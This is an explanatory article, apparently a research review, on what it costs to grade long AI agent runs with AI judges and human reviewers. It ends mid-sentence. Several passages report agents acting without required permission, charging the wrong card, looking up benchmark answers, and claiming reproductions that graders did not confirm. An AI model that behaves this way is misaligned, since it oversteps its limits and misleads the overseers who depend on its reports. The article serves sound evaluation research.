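# The cost of AI and human review of long agent runs

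## What is paid for when a long agent run is graded?

Grading an AI agent means deciding, once it has finished, whether it did its task and did it properly. An agent is a language model that carries out an instruction on its own by repeatedly using tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and reading the results. Developers grade agents to compare models, pick training examples and check on agents that already work for customers. When models only answered questions, a grader could often compare the answer with a key. An agent that works for hours leaves files, messages and a record of hundreds of steps, and a person or a program has to go through them.

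Suppose an agent gets two files, a city's daily bicycle counts and its weather records. Its instruction is to find out how much rain reduces cycling and to hand in the code, a chart and a two-page report. One attempt, from the instruction to the final output, is a *run*. A *step* is a single action together with what the agent saw and wrote at that point, such as opening the counts and noticing that March is missing. The steps in order make up the *trajectory*. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses "trial" for the run and "transcript" for the trajectory, and other authors use "rollout", "trace" or "log".

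A *rubric* lists the requirements a good run must satisfy, and each requirement that can be graded separately is a *criterion*. For the bicycle task, one criterion might be that the code runs from start to finish, and another might be that the analysis handles the missing days sensibly. *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer on a person's behalf, has 3 to 13 criteria per task, weighted by importance. PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce research papers, has far longer rubrics. An *AI judge* is a second model that reads the run or its products and returns a grade. The grade may be a *verdict*, which is a single pass or fail for the whole run, or a label for each step or criterion.

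### Final state, product and trajectory

The final state is how things stand when the agent stops. A short test program can check, for example, whether the results file exists and whether the script finishes without an error. Repeating the check costs almost nothing. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, and the test is whether the reservation is in the database.

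The product is the code or the report itself, and tests cover only part of its quality. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with tests attached. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after adjusting for the maintainers' strictness (they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had in fact merged). Some rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and others were just badly written. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the share may well differ for current agents.

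*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) describes two tasks in the web framework Django whose tests were faulty. In one, a change passed every designated test but also altered how queries with an explicit sort order group their results, which nobody had asked for. In the other, the tests required a return value that the issue never mentioned, and none of fifteen systems passed. Someone who read the code alongside the request could have noticed either fault.

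The trajectory matters because an agent can reach the right result by a bad route. The bicycle agent might have invented the March numbers, and the chart would still look fine. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) ran 14 models on 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient get care from insurers, clinics and suppliers. Of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke a procedural rule on the way, most often by acting without a necessary permission. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success" and found it in about 27% of GPT-5's successes on simulated customer service and over three quarters of a Mistral model's. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to help search agents' logs, and found some agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online and others that charged the wrong credit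 card for a flight.

A program can check a rule once somebody has turned it into a condition on logged actions. In *BABA-Bench*, the simulator caught the violations by checking every action against permissions that expert advocates had helped to specify in advance. The cases also contained 134 rules of conduct that call for a judgment about the transcript, but Vasudevan and colleagues left those out of the grade. A human or model reader has to judge whether the bicycle report's conclusion follows from its chart, or whether the agent had a good reason to drop March.

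In its guide, Anthropic cautions against grading an agent's route too closely, because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody planned for, and often prefers to grade what the agent produced. It still tells engineers to read transcripts, partly to check the graders. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published computations. A researcher then found several faults, including that the grader rejected 96.12 when the answer key had 96.124991. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive setup around it, the model scored 95%.

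### The bill for one run

The cost of a graded run is a sum of five items:

cost per graded run = producing the run + re-executing its output + judge tokens + human hours + a share of the fixed costs

**Producing the run** is part of the cost of grading when the run exists only to be graded, as a benchmark run does. If a customer ordered the work, the customer has already paid for the run, and the grader gets the trajectory for free. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each. In *BABA-Bench*, the average cost per run ranged from $0.20 with the cheapest model to $5.46 with the most expensive.

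**Re-executing the output.** Reading code is a poor substitute for running it. The AI judge that Gerek and colleagues used gave 0.94 out of 1 to a change with a stray line that stopped the software from loading. Computer time for a small project is cheap. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list puts a 20-minute session in a container (an isolated computing environment) at $0.03 with 1 GB of memory. The same session with 64 GB is $1.92, so repeating a three-hour analysis that needs that much memory would cost about $17. Someone also has to build an environment in which the code runs, and Gerek and colleagues point out that this cost recurs with each new code repository and is hard to predict.

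**Human hours.** *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024) is an early comparison of the cost of human and AI grading. Three people spent 86.5 hours in total grading agents on a set of AI-development tasks, which would cost $1,297.50 at $15 an hour. An AI judge that could look through the agents' files did the same grading in about two hours for $30.58. Fifteen dollars an hour is a very low wage for an AI expert, and at $60 the human grading would cost $5,190. Because of this expense, people usually read only some of the runs. The share they read is the *review rate*. At a review rate of 10%, the average cost of human review per run is a tenth of the cost of reading one run. Some teams use a *cascade*, in which cheap checks settle the easy runs and more expensive graders handle the rest.

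### What a judge call costs

Model providers charge by the *token*, a small unit of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Input tokens are what the model reads and output tokens what it writes. *Cached input* is text that the model has recently read and that the customer sends again, at a fraction of the normal price. OpenAI multiplies the tokens in each category by their rate and adds up the results:

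cost of a judge call = new input tokens × input price + cached input tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million tokens of new input, $0.10 per million of cached input and $10 per million of output. Suppose the bicycle trajectory is 80,000 tokens long, and the judge has just read it to grade one criterion. To grade the next, the judge reads the same 80,000 tokens from the cache ($0.008) and 10,000 new tokens containing the relevant code and the criterion ($0.02), then writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and grade ($0.02). The call costs $0.048, compared with $0.20 without the cache.

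Putting text into the cache for half an hour costs $2.50 per million tokens with this model, instead of the usual $2. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the same 25% surcharge for a five-minute cache, and re-reading the text once saves more than the surcharge. Anthropic also halves its token prices for customers who can wait for the results, which suits most grading outside a training loop. Long trajectories can cost more per token, though. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and $0.50 for longer ones. The higher rate applies to the whole prompt, so a trajectory slightly over the limit costs five times as much to read as one slightly under it.

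The split between reading and writing costs depends on the judge. The GPT-4o judge in *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026), which selects coding trajectories for training, reads about 28,000 tokens per trajectory and writes only 200. Each trajectory costs 7.2 cents to judge, nearly all of it for reading, and a pool of 38,382 costs about $2,750. Writing accounts for a larger share of the cost when judges reason at length. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) measured the AgentRx evaluator at roughly 54,000 input and 10,900 output tokens per trajectory on one dataset. At the current OpenAI and Anthropic prices above, output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, so AgentRx's writing would cost about as much as its reading.

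These costs are for a single *judge call*, one request to the judge. A run may need many calls, as in *MyPCBench*, where the judge receives the full trajectory with every screenshot once per criterion. Calls also multiply when the judge gathers evidence. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a judge that reads fixed material from one that can reopen files, query a database or run the code again before it decides. These checks can be needed because a log may lack a decisive fact, such as a file's final contents. They add cost and delay, and the delay accumulates when each check depends on the one before. Cost and time need not rise together. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, the evidence-seeking judge cost only about a dollar more in total than a plain one ($30.58 against $29.63) because it selected what to read, but it took nearly eleven times as long.

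### Costs that come once

Each run incurs the costs of producing it, re-executing its output and paying for judge tokens, plus human hours if people read it. The rubric is a one-time cost per task. Gerek and colleagues had an agent explore each code repository and write the rubric, at a median cost of $0.25. An AI judge then graded each proposed change against the rubric for about half a cent. Judging costs this little because the judge is given only the problem and the changed lines, not the trajectory. For a single change, the rubric makes up 98% of the combined cost of the rubric and judging. That combined cost falls to about 2 cents per change with 15 changes to the same task, and to less than one cent with 100.

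The cost of writing a rubric also depends on caching, because an agent usually resends its history to the model at every step, and the rubric-writing agent took a median of 27 steps. When Gerek and colleagues ran 44 tasks both ways, rubric writing cost $41.22 without caching and $13.77 with it.

These savings depend on the same task recurring, as it does in a benchmark or in training. An agent in a company may get a different request each time. Writing a rubric for each request is then a recurring cost, and the alternative is a general rubric with no criteria specific to the job.

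The other large fixed cost is *gold labels*, the expert human grades against which a team checks its AI judge. For *ClawTrack* (2026), three annotators with at least three years' experience in their fields each scored 50 sampled turns of agents' work on four qualities, producing 600 scores for a fairly small check. The judge's agreement with the annotators was 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and the annotators' agreement with one another was 0.87. Hiring several people to grade each item is expensive, but a team needs to know how well they agree with one another to tell whether 0.85 is good. The team can reuse the labels to test a cheaper judge later, but will probably need new ones if the agents start doing a different kind of work.

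With invented but plausible figures, a team that grades 1,000 runs of the bicycle task on five criteria, and pays its experts $60 an hour, might have this bill:

| Item | Assumption | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the run | one attempt by the agent | $2.00 |
| Re-executing its output | one 20-minute session, 1 GB | $0.03 |
| Judge tokens | a first call at $0.24, which fills the cache, and four at $0.048 | $0.43 |
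| Human hours | 10% review rate, half an hour per reading | $3.00 |
| Rubric and gold labels | 20 expert hours, spread over 1,000 runs | $1.20 |
| Total | | $6.66 |

People's time makes up nearly two thirds of the total cost, although people read only one run in ten. If the team graded 50 runs instead of 1,000, each run's share of the fixed costs would rise from $1.20 to $24 and exceed all its other costs.

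### Measures of a judge's accuracy

The money buys correct grades, and four measures of correctness recur in the research. Suppose experts have gold-labelled 100 bicycle runs and found 10 faulty. An AI judge flags 12 runs as faulty, 8 of them correctly.

Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines *accuracy* as the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions. The judge flagged four good runs and missed two faulty ones, so 94 of its 100 grades were correct, an accuracy of 94%.

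*Precision* is the share of flagged runs that really are faulty. Here it is 8 out of 12, or 67%.

*Recall* is the share of faulty runs that the judge flagged. Here it is 8 out of 10, or 80%.

*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low whenever either is low. This judge's F1 is about 73%.

Accuracy can make a judge look better than it is when faults are rare. If 10 of 100 runs were faulty, a program that passed every run without reading it would cost nothing and be 90% accurate, but its recall for faulty runs would be zero. Studies also differ in whether they measure precision and recall for finding faulty runs or successful ones, and the same judge can have quite different scores on the two.

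## What does it cost to grade one attempt at reproducing a research paper?

Few developers publish what it costs to run and grade agents. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) examined eight well-known agent benchmark papers and found that none disclosed the cost of running the models.

In April 2025, OpenAI released PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) give figures for expert hours, tokens and dollars, and they test five models as judges against expert grades. The dollar amounts are out of date because the models and prices are from March 2025, but the same factors would determine the cost today.

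### How PaperBench grades an attempt

The benchmark has 20 papers, all from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). An agent gets one paper and some clarifications from its authors, but never sees the rubric. It has to write the code for the experiments without looking at the authors' own code, then submit it in a folder with a script that is supposed to run everything.

When the agent has finished, the researchers copy the folder to a clean machine with a graphics processor and run the script there, so that an agent gets no credit for results it merely typed into a file. They allowed 12 hours, but the agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average. Re-execution was very cheap, probably because most attempts were so incomplete. A script that really repeated a paper's experiments could take much longer.

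The rubric for each paper is a tree of requirements. The top requirement is that the paper has been reproduced, the next level covers its main contributions, and the levels below that get more specific. In one rubric, a branch runs from "the necessary methods" through a particular neural network to how that network rounds its input. Only the requirements at the ends of the branches, the criteria, get a pass or a fail. The score of each requirement above them is the weighted average of the scores directly beneath it, using weights that the rubric's writers chose. The score at the top is the attempt's final grade.

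The rubrics contain 8,316 criteria in total, an average of about 416 per paper. The median is only 192, and individual rubrics range from 69 criteria to 1,963. Of these criteria, 3,674 concern whether the code is correct, 4,076 whether the script actually ran some experiment, and 566 whether the results match those in the paper. An attempt without a script automatically fails all the criteria about execution and results.

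The agents did badly by this standard. In the main experiment the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21%.

### Expert hours

In preliminary experiments, Starace and colleagues found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt. For a chart that compares people with AI judges, they assumed 12 hours at $100 an hour, or $1,200 per attempt.

The rubrics suggest a much higher cost. Their writers split requirements until they thought an expert who knew the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 416 criteria would take 104 hours and cost $10,400. An expert who finished in 12 hours would spend less than two minutes on each criterion.

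The two figures are compatible because 15 minutes is a ceiling, and most criteria probably take far less. Many criteria can also be checked against the same evidence. In the longest rubric, 1,815 of the 1,963 criteria are about whether the script ran something, and a person can presumably settle a lot of these together from the log. If the script crashed early, whole branches of the rubric fail at once. A person also needs to read the paper and learn the code only once, however long the rubric is.

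Still, 12 hours is an assumption, and "tens of hours" suggests it is low. At 30 hours, the cost would be $3,000. The cost would probably rise further with better agents, because graders have more to check in an attempt that mostly works.

Writing the rubrics took even more work. Two research engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's authors then checked it, often over several rounds. Each rubric took weeks to finish and, on average, many tens of hours of work. Starace and colleagues approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part, and they found it hard to train other people to write good enough rubrics.

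If a rubric takes 50 hours at $100 an hour, it costs $5,000. The team made 646 runs for its results, about 32 per paper, so each run's share of the rubric would be around $155. That is more than twice the cost of grading the run with the AI judge the team chose.

Models might take over some of this work. In early 2025, Starace and colleagues found that frontier models struggled to write a reliable rubric from start to finish. An agent wrote cheap rubrics for Gerek and colleagues in 2026, but each covered a single change to existing software, where a dozen criteria is a lot, so the same method may not work for a whole research paper. Better judges could also help indirectly. Starace and colleagues point out that a rubric doesn't have to divide the task as finely when the judge is more reliable.

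### The AI judge, criterion by criterion

The AI judge in PaperBench, *SimpleJudge*, grades every criterion separately and starts afresh each time:

1. A program removes files that are of no use for the criterion, such as installed software packages.
2. If the remaining files fit into the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), the judge gets all of them. If they don't, the judge first ranks the files by their relevance to the criterion, and the program keeps the top ten, or as many of those as fit.
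3. The judge receives the full text of the research paper, the authors' clarifications, other parts of the rubric for context, the files and the criterion. It writes down what a correct solution would look like, compares the files with that, and gives a 1 or a 0.
4. A second model, GPT-4o, converts the written answer into a score that a program can read.

An average rubric has 416 criteria, and the judge rereads the paper and many of the same files for each one. Starace and colleagues put the total at around 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens per attempt, or roughly 120,000 tokens read and 4,800 written per criterion. With o3-mini, a small reasoning model of the time, grading cost $66 per attempt, or about 16 cents per criterion.

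Nearly all of those tokens are input. At the current prices of GPT-6.2 Sol, the input would cost $100 and the output $20, so moving to a newer model does not automatically make grading cheaper. Caching could reduce the cost. Starace and colleagues calculated their costs by multiplying tokens by list prices and did not mention a discount for repeated text. If four fifths of the input came from the cache, grading an attempt with GPT-6.2 Sol would cost less than $50.

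To measure the judge's accuracy, the team built *JudgeEval*, a set of partial reproductions of five papers that experts had graded criterion by criterion. They then ran SimpleJudge on it with five models. The scores below are F1, averaged over the papers.

| Judge model | Cost per attempt | F1, all criteria | F1, code | F1, execution | F1, results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | $0 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
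| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| o1-mini | $72 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The cheapest judge was not much better than guessing. Using o3-mini instead cost $58 more and raised F1 by 0.24, while o1 cost another $764 and raised it by only 0.01 more. GPT-4o cost almost twice as much as o3-mini and was clearly worse. Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini for their main results, which seems right given these numbers. With only five papers, a difference of 0.01 could easily be chance, and they say o1's small lead on code and execution may be noise.

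The accuracy of o3-mini was also 0.83, so it got about one criterion in six wrong, or around 70 in an average rubric. The final grade can be more accurate than the individual judgments, because wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel out in the weighted average. These errors would not cancel out if the judge were consistently too lenient or too strict, or if it made its mistakes on the criteria with the most weight.

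The 0.83 may not apply to a typical agent's attempt, which may look quite different from the five reproductions in JudgeEval. Those were either new code or modified versions of the papers' original code. The comparison also treats the expert grades as perfect, although two experts would surely disagree about some criteria. A larger test would have been expensive, since grading five attempts at 12 hours each already comes to 60 hours of expert time, or $6,000.

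### When the judge costs more than the run

A 12-hour attempt by an agent based on o1 cost about $400 in model use. Grading it with o3-mini cost about a sixth as much. Grading it with o1 would have cost $830, about twice as much as the attempt itself, and an expert would have cost $1,200, about three times as much as the attempt.

Grading an attempt can cost more than producing it, even when the same model does both. The rubric divides one attempt into hundreds of small questions, and the judge rereads the material for each.

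One attempt per paper is not enough because the results vary a lot. With o3-mini as the agent, three attempts at the same paper scored 68%, 54% and 14%. Starace and colleagues generally ran each agent three times on each paper, for a total of 60 attempts per agent. At the price of the o1-based agent, those runs cost $24,000. Grading them costs about $4,000 with o3-mini, $50,000 with o1, or $72,000 with experts who take 12 hours per attempt.

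The check for cheating, by contrast, needed very little human time. A program searched the agents' logs for forbidden websites, such as the one with the authors' code, and people reviewed only the hits. They disqualified 10 of the 646 runs. The search could find only the sites on its list.

### Two ways to make the grading cheaper

*PaperBench Code-Dev* is a variant that grades only the criteria about code. Nobody runs the reproduction script, and the agents do not need a GPU. Grading an attempt with o3-mini costs about $10 instead of $66. Starace and colleagues also expect that the runs could be half as long, which would save another $200 per run with the o1 agent.

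That is a big saving, but the code-only variant measures something different. Across o1's attempts, the correlation between the code-only score and the full score was 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match. The code-only score therefore accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the full one (0.48 squared is 0.23). o1 wrote a lot of plausible code that it never got to run properly, which helps explain the difference. In the full benchmark, with instructions that kept it working for the whole 12 hours, it passed 43% of the code criteria by weight, but only 4.5% of those about execution and none of those about results.

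The judge is also weakest on code, where o3-mini's F1 was 0.72, compared with 0.94 for results. The cheap variant therefore keeps the least reliable grades and drops the most reliable ones. Starace and colleagues recommend this variant only as a noisy first indication, which seems about right.

The researchers also tried grading whole branches of the rubric at once. They merged all the criteria in a branch below a chosen level into one long requirement, which the judge scored between 0 and 1. On one attempt from JudgeEval, merging everything below the third level cut the grading cost to a tenth, and the final score stayed close to the one from the full rubric. The same saving would bring the average cost down to about $7.

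Starace and colleagues attribute the saving to the judge writing out fewer decisions, but their token counts suggest that this accounts for the smaller part of it. Only 2 million of the 52 million tokens were output, and even if each cost five times as much as an input token, output would make up only a sixth of the cost. Most of a tenfold saving has to come from sending the paper and the files fewer times.

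A single attempt is limited evidence. Starace and colleagues call the result preliminary and mention other cases in which the method performed unsatisfactorily. A matching final score is also a fairly weak test, since the judge could grade one branch too high and another too low and still reach the same total. A developer who wants to know which part of the reproduction failed needs the separate grades to be right.

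### Newer judges

The judges in JudgeEval are now several generations old, and there is some evidence that newer ones do better. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test in which agents build financial spreadsheets, uses GPT-5.6 Sol as its judge. Experts graded 12 attempts, and the judge agreed with them on 96.4% of 1,152 criteria, with an F1 of 0.90. Spreadsheets may be easier to check than research code, so the improvement over 0.83 may not all be due to the model. When the judge graded the same attempts three times, it gave the same answer each time for 90% of the criteria. Two gradings differed on the overall pass or fail in only 1.5% of cases.

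PaperBench users still have a reason to keep the old judge. The instructions for Inspect Evals' *PaperBench*, an open re-implementation still in progress, use o3-mini for grading and tell users to keep the same judge when comparing agents. Otherwise a stricter judge could make a better agent look worse. A team that changes its judge would have to pay to grade its old attempts again to keep the scores comparable.

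Another way to spend less is to use fewer papers. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on 10 of PaperBench's 20 papers, choosing ones that need less than 10 GB of external data. Halving the number of papers roughly halves the cost of grading, but the results can't be compared directly with those for the full set. OpenAI reported the scores but not what the grading cost.

### Later benchmarks with fewer things to grade

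More recent benchmarks for reproducing research mostly avoid rubrics with hundreds of criteria. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference, using one result from each, such as an accuracy of 79.42% on a particular set of images. The agent has to run the experiment itself and get within a set tolerance of that number. It may use the original code if the paper's authors released it.

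Claude Sonnet 5 grades the runs. It reads the transcript and the saved files, traces each reported number back to the computation that produced it, and writes small programs to recalculate results when the records leave doubt. It does not repeat the experiment. Scores range from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counts as a successful reproduction. A run that reports a number copied from the paper scores zero.

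Three people also graded all 396 runs that started, one person per run, without seeing the judge's scores. This would hardly have been practical with 416 criteria per run. The judge's F1 against their grades was 0.82 on whether the paper had been reproduced. Salunkhe and colleagues compare this with PaperBench's 0.83, but their figure is for verdicts on whole runs and PaperBench's is for single criteria, so the similarity doesn't mean much.

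Producing a run cost $12.21 on average, excluding grading. Most of that was for computing time, and the rest was for the agent's tokens. Salunkhe and colleagues did not use Claude, GPT or Gemini models as agents because of their cost. A judge as expensive as the $66 one in PaperBench would cost about five times as much as the run, so cheap grading matters even more for a benchmark with cheap agents.

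Agents' own reports of success are too unreliable to use as grades, though they would be the cheapest option. In Salunkhe and colleagues' results, the agents claimed 128 successful reproductions and the judge confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed. Some errors went the other way, as when DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 successes and the judge found 27.

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), by physicists at Peking University, contains 30 tasks, each based on a physics paper. Before the runs, experts reproduced each paper and another expert verified each task. A grading agent then uses a detailed rubric to compare an attempt with the experts' code and numbers. Agreement with the reference data makes up 60% of the score. Qiu and colleagues give no cost for the grading agent, but reproducing 30 papers must have taken a lot of expert time.

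The largest effort so far had no such preparation. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in 2026 in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to check the claims of 2,226 conference papers. They produced 6,816 records of attempts. Grading those would have cost about $450,000 at PaperBench's $66 each, or more than $8 million with experts at $1,200 each. The organisers relied on automated judging of 35,908 claims, about 16 per paper. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers told the judge not to trust an agent's assessment of its own work, and re-verified every claim that an attempt had supposedly shown to be false. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

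## How many hours do people need to review other kinds of long run?

An expert needs tens of hours to grade a PaperBench attempt, largely because the rubric is so long. For other kinds of long run, the reported human time ranges from about half an hour to more than 16 hours per run, mainly because some graders have to record much more detail than others. The time also depends on the length of the run, the quality of the work, the expertise needed to judge it, and the number of people who read each run independently.

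### A verdict on each run

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, collected runs of up to 100 steps in which agents operated websites, phones and desktop computers. To test AI judges, they needed gold labels for whether the agent in each run had done what it was told.

Six graduate students in computer science did most of the reading. They first tried out the applications to learn what an agent could do in them. Three students then read each run independently, including every screenshot, action and piece of written reasoning, and each gave a verdict and wrote down why. They needed to read the earlier steps because Sun and colleagues counted a correct answer as a failure if the agent had guessed it or supplied it from memory, which the final screen would not show. The students also scored successful runs for efficiency and for sticking to the user's intent, and tagged failed runs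 with the kind of error.

If all three readers agreed, the team accepted their verdict. They disagreed on 282 of 1,128 runs, and two senior researchers reviewed each of those together and decided. The team dropped 109 runs with quality problems, which left 1,019. It later re-examined 373 of those as candidates for a subset of especially hard cases.

All this took roughly 800 hours, or 47 minutes for each run they kept. Three readings of each of the 1,128 runs make 3,384 readings. One reading took somewhat less than 14 minutes on average, since the 800 hours also include the senior researchers' work.

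### Labels on every step

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked annotators for far more detail in *OSWorld-Pro*. Their 305 runs, which also show agents operating a computer, average 55 steps, and the longest has 149. Each task has about nine subgoals that the agent must complete in order, such as creating a spreadsheet, adding totals and then inserting a chart. For every step, an annotator recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress towards it and whether the step completed it. That makes 67,264 labels, or about 220 per run.

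An annotator needed 5 to 20 hours per task, depending on the number of steps. The whole project took more than 5,000 person-hours, or over 16 hours per run and about 18 minutes per step.

Part of that time went on review. At first, a reviewer read an annotator's labels and commented on them. Reviewers were good at pointing out particular mistakes, but the runs took so long to work through that they struggled to give comprehensive feedback. Wang and colleagues therefore had reviewers label the whole run first, without seeing the annotator's work. The software then highlighted the differences, and the reviewer commented on those. If the two sets of labels differed on more than 5% of the steps, the annotator had to rework the task.

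This makes a review take about as long as the original labelling, but it is hard to see a good shortcut. Someone who only reads the existing labels will probably catch the ones that look odd. To notice a plausible label that is wrong, the reviewer has to work out what was happening on the computer at that step, which is most of the work of labelling it. A wrong label for feasibility can also lead to two more wrong labels, because the guidelines say that a step aimed at an infeasible subgoal can neither make progress nor complete anything.

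Step labels therefore took about twenty times as long per run as verdicts (16 hours against 47 minutes). The gap is larger per reader, because each verdict had at least three readers and each set of step labels had two. If the 5,000 hours cover both the annotator and the reviewer, each spent about 8 hours on a run, around 35 times as long as a 14-minute reading for a verdict. The two projects used different runs, which may explain some of the gap, but surely not most of it. Someone giving a verdict can move quickly through steps that obviously don't matter, whereas someone labelling steps has to make up to four decisions about each one.

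Step labels can reveal problems that a verdict on the whole run can miss. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. A team that wants to make its agent faster needs that detail, but it isn't worth the money if the team only wants a success rate. Labelling each subgoal instead of each step might be a good compromise. It would require about nine labels per run, though a reader would still have to go through the whole run.

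### Reviewing professional work

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a report or building a spreadsheet. Experts from the same occupation compared the model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. The 220 tasks that OpenAI made public took a professional 404 minutes on average. Grading a comparison took over an hour on average, and 109 minutes the first time an expert graded a particular task.

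The first grading probably takes longer because the expert has to read the request and the reference files, so giving one expert several attempts at the same task should save time. But the earlier attempts could influence how the expert sees the later ones. Some evidence from METR is reassuring. Its software maintainers reviewed several models' fixes for the same issue in separate rounds, and they didn't become noticeably stricter or more lenient as they went along.

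Patwardhan and colleagues had each model do each of 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each result. That comes to 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work at an hour per comparison.

Review time also limits how much time an agent can save. GPT-5 produced its results about 90 times faster than the professionals. But when Patwardhan and colleagues added the time for an expert to review the result and redo the task if it wasn't good enough, it was only 1.12 times faster. A better model would leave less to redo, but if review takes 109 minutes, even a model that never failed could not make a 404-minute task four times faster.

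The projects in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) are much bigger. They include architecture, video and game development, and took freelancers 28.9 hours on average. Graders needed only 11.4 minutes to decide whether a reasonable client would accept an agent's work, and 17.4 minutes to compare the work of two agents.

Grading was quick mainly because most of the work was bad. Clients would have accepted only 2.5% of the best agent's projects, and a grader can quickly reject an 8-second video when the client asked for 8 minutes. Mazeika and colleagues told graders to stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw, and to spend no more than 20 minutes on an accept-or-reject decision. They also expected grading times to rise as agents improved. Agents are much better now than in 2025, so 11.4 minutes is probably too low for current ones.

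The size of a task is therefore a poor guide to how long its review will take. Experts reviewing GDPval's tasks needed more than a quarter of the time it takes to do the work, while graders of the freelance projects needed less than 1%. Reviewers have to read more of an agent's work when its mistakes are less obvious.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried detailed rubrics for each project but dropped them because an agent's work, particularly in design, could satisfy the individual requirements and still fall short of professional standards. For these projects, making one overall judgment was both quicker and better.

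The time people need to review an agent's code is harder to estimate. METR asked its maintainers to record their reviewing time but did not publish the figures. METR's *Research Update* (2025) estimates, from 15 earlier code changes, that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make a change ready for use. That estimate is for repairing the code, so a reviewer who only has to accept or reject it might need much less time.

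The table compares the studies that do give reading times.

| Study | What graders record | Time per reading | Readers per run | Human time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Accept or reject | 11 minutes | 2 or 3 | 23 to 34 minutes |
| Sun and colleagues | Pass or fail, plus a few scores or tags | At most 14 minutes | 3, plus 2 senior reviewers if they disagree | 47 minutes |
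| Patwardhan and colleagues | Better than, worse than or as good as a professional's work | Over 1 hour | 3 | Over 3 hours |
| Wang and colleagues | Up to four labels per step | About 8 hours | 2 | Over 16 hours |

### What the hours cost

Researchers report hours more often than pay. Wang and colleagues write that their annotators received fair pay under local labour laws, but give no rates. The dollar figures in such studies are often based on an assumed wage, such as the $100 an hour in PaperBench.

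Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a 109-minute review costs $86, or about $47 an hour. They used the median wage for each occupation, although their experts had 14 years of experience on average, and they acknowledge that the real cost is probably higher. At $100 an hour, the same review would cost $182. Neither figure includes the cost of finding the experts, who had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz.

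If graders earn $15 an hour, a verdict at 47 minutes per run would cost $12, and step labels at 16.4 hours per run would cost $246. At $100 an hour, they would cost $79 and $1,640. Switching from verdicts to step labels raises the cost about twentyfold, compared with almost sevenfold for the higher pay.

Even low-paid human grading can cost more than the agent's run. The agents' work in *Remote Labor Index* cost $2.34 per project. A single 11.4-minute reading by a grader paid $15 an hour would cost $2.85.

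Wang and colleagues hired 25 annotators and reviewers through a vendor, more than half of them in India and about a quarter in Nigeria. All the annotators had a degree and at least six months' experience of labelling this kind of run. They also had to pass tests of English and Linux, but they did not need to be specialists in the subject of each task. Only tasks that involved coding went to a separate technical group. That seems a sensible way to save money, since a project pays for technical skills only where it needs them.

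Some experts are hard to recruit at any price. METR wanted reviewers who maintain the software that the agents had changed. It recruited four by cold email, and they covered only 3 of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified and 95 of its 500 issues. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other reviewers rated their reviews highly. Such a bonus may well make people more careful, but someone has to spend time rating the reviews.

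### What a second reader adds

Having a second person read every run roughly doubles the cost of human grading, but the team learns how reliable its labels are and can correct them. To estimate reliability, the second reader needs only a sample of the runs. Correcting the labels costs more because the second reader has to read every run that might be mislabeled.

Wang and colleagues measured how well the annotators' labels matched the ones that reviewers gave before seeing them. On Cohen's kappa, they found:

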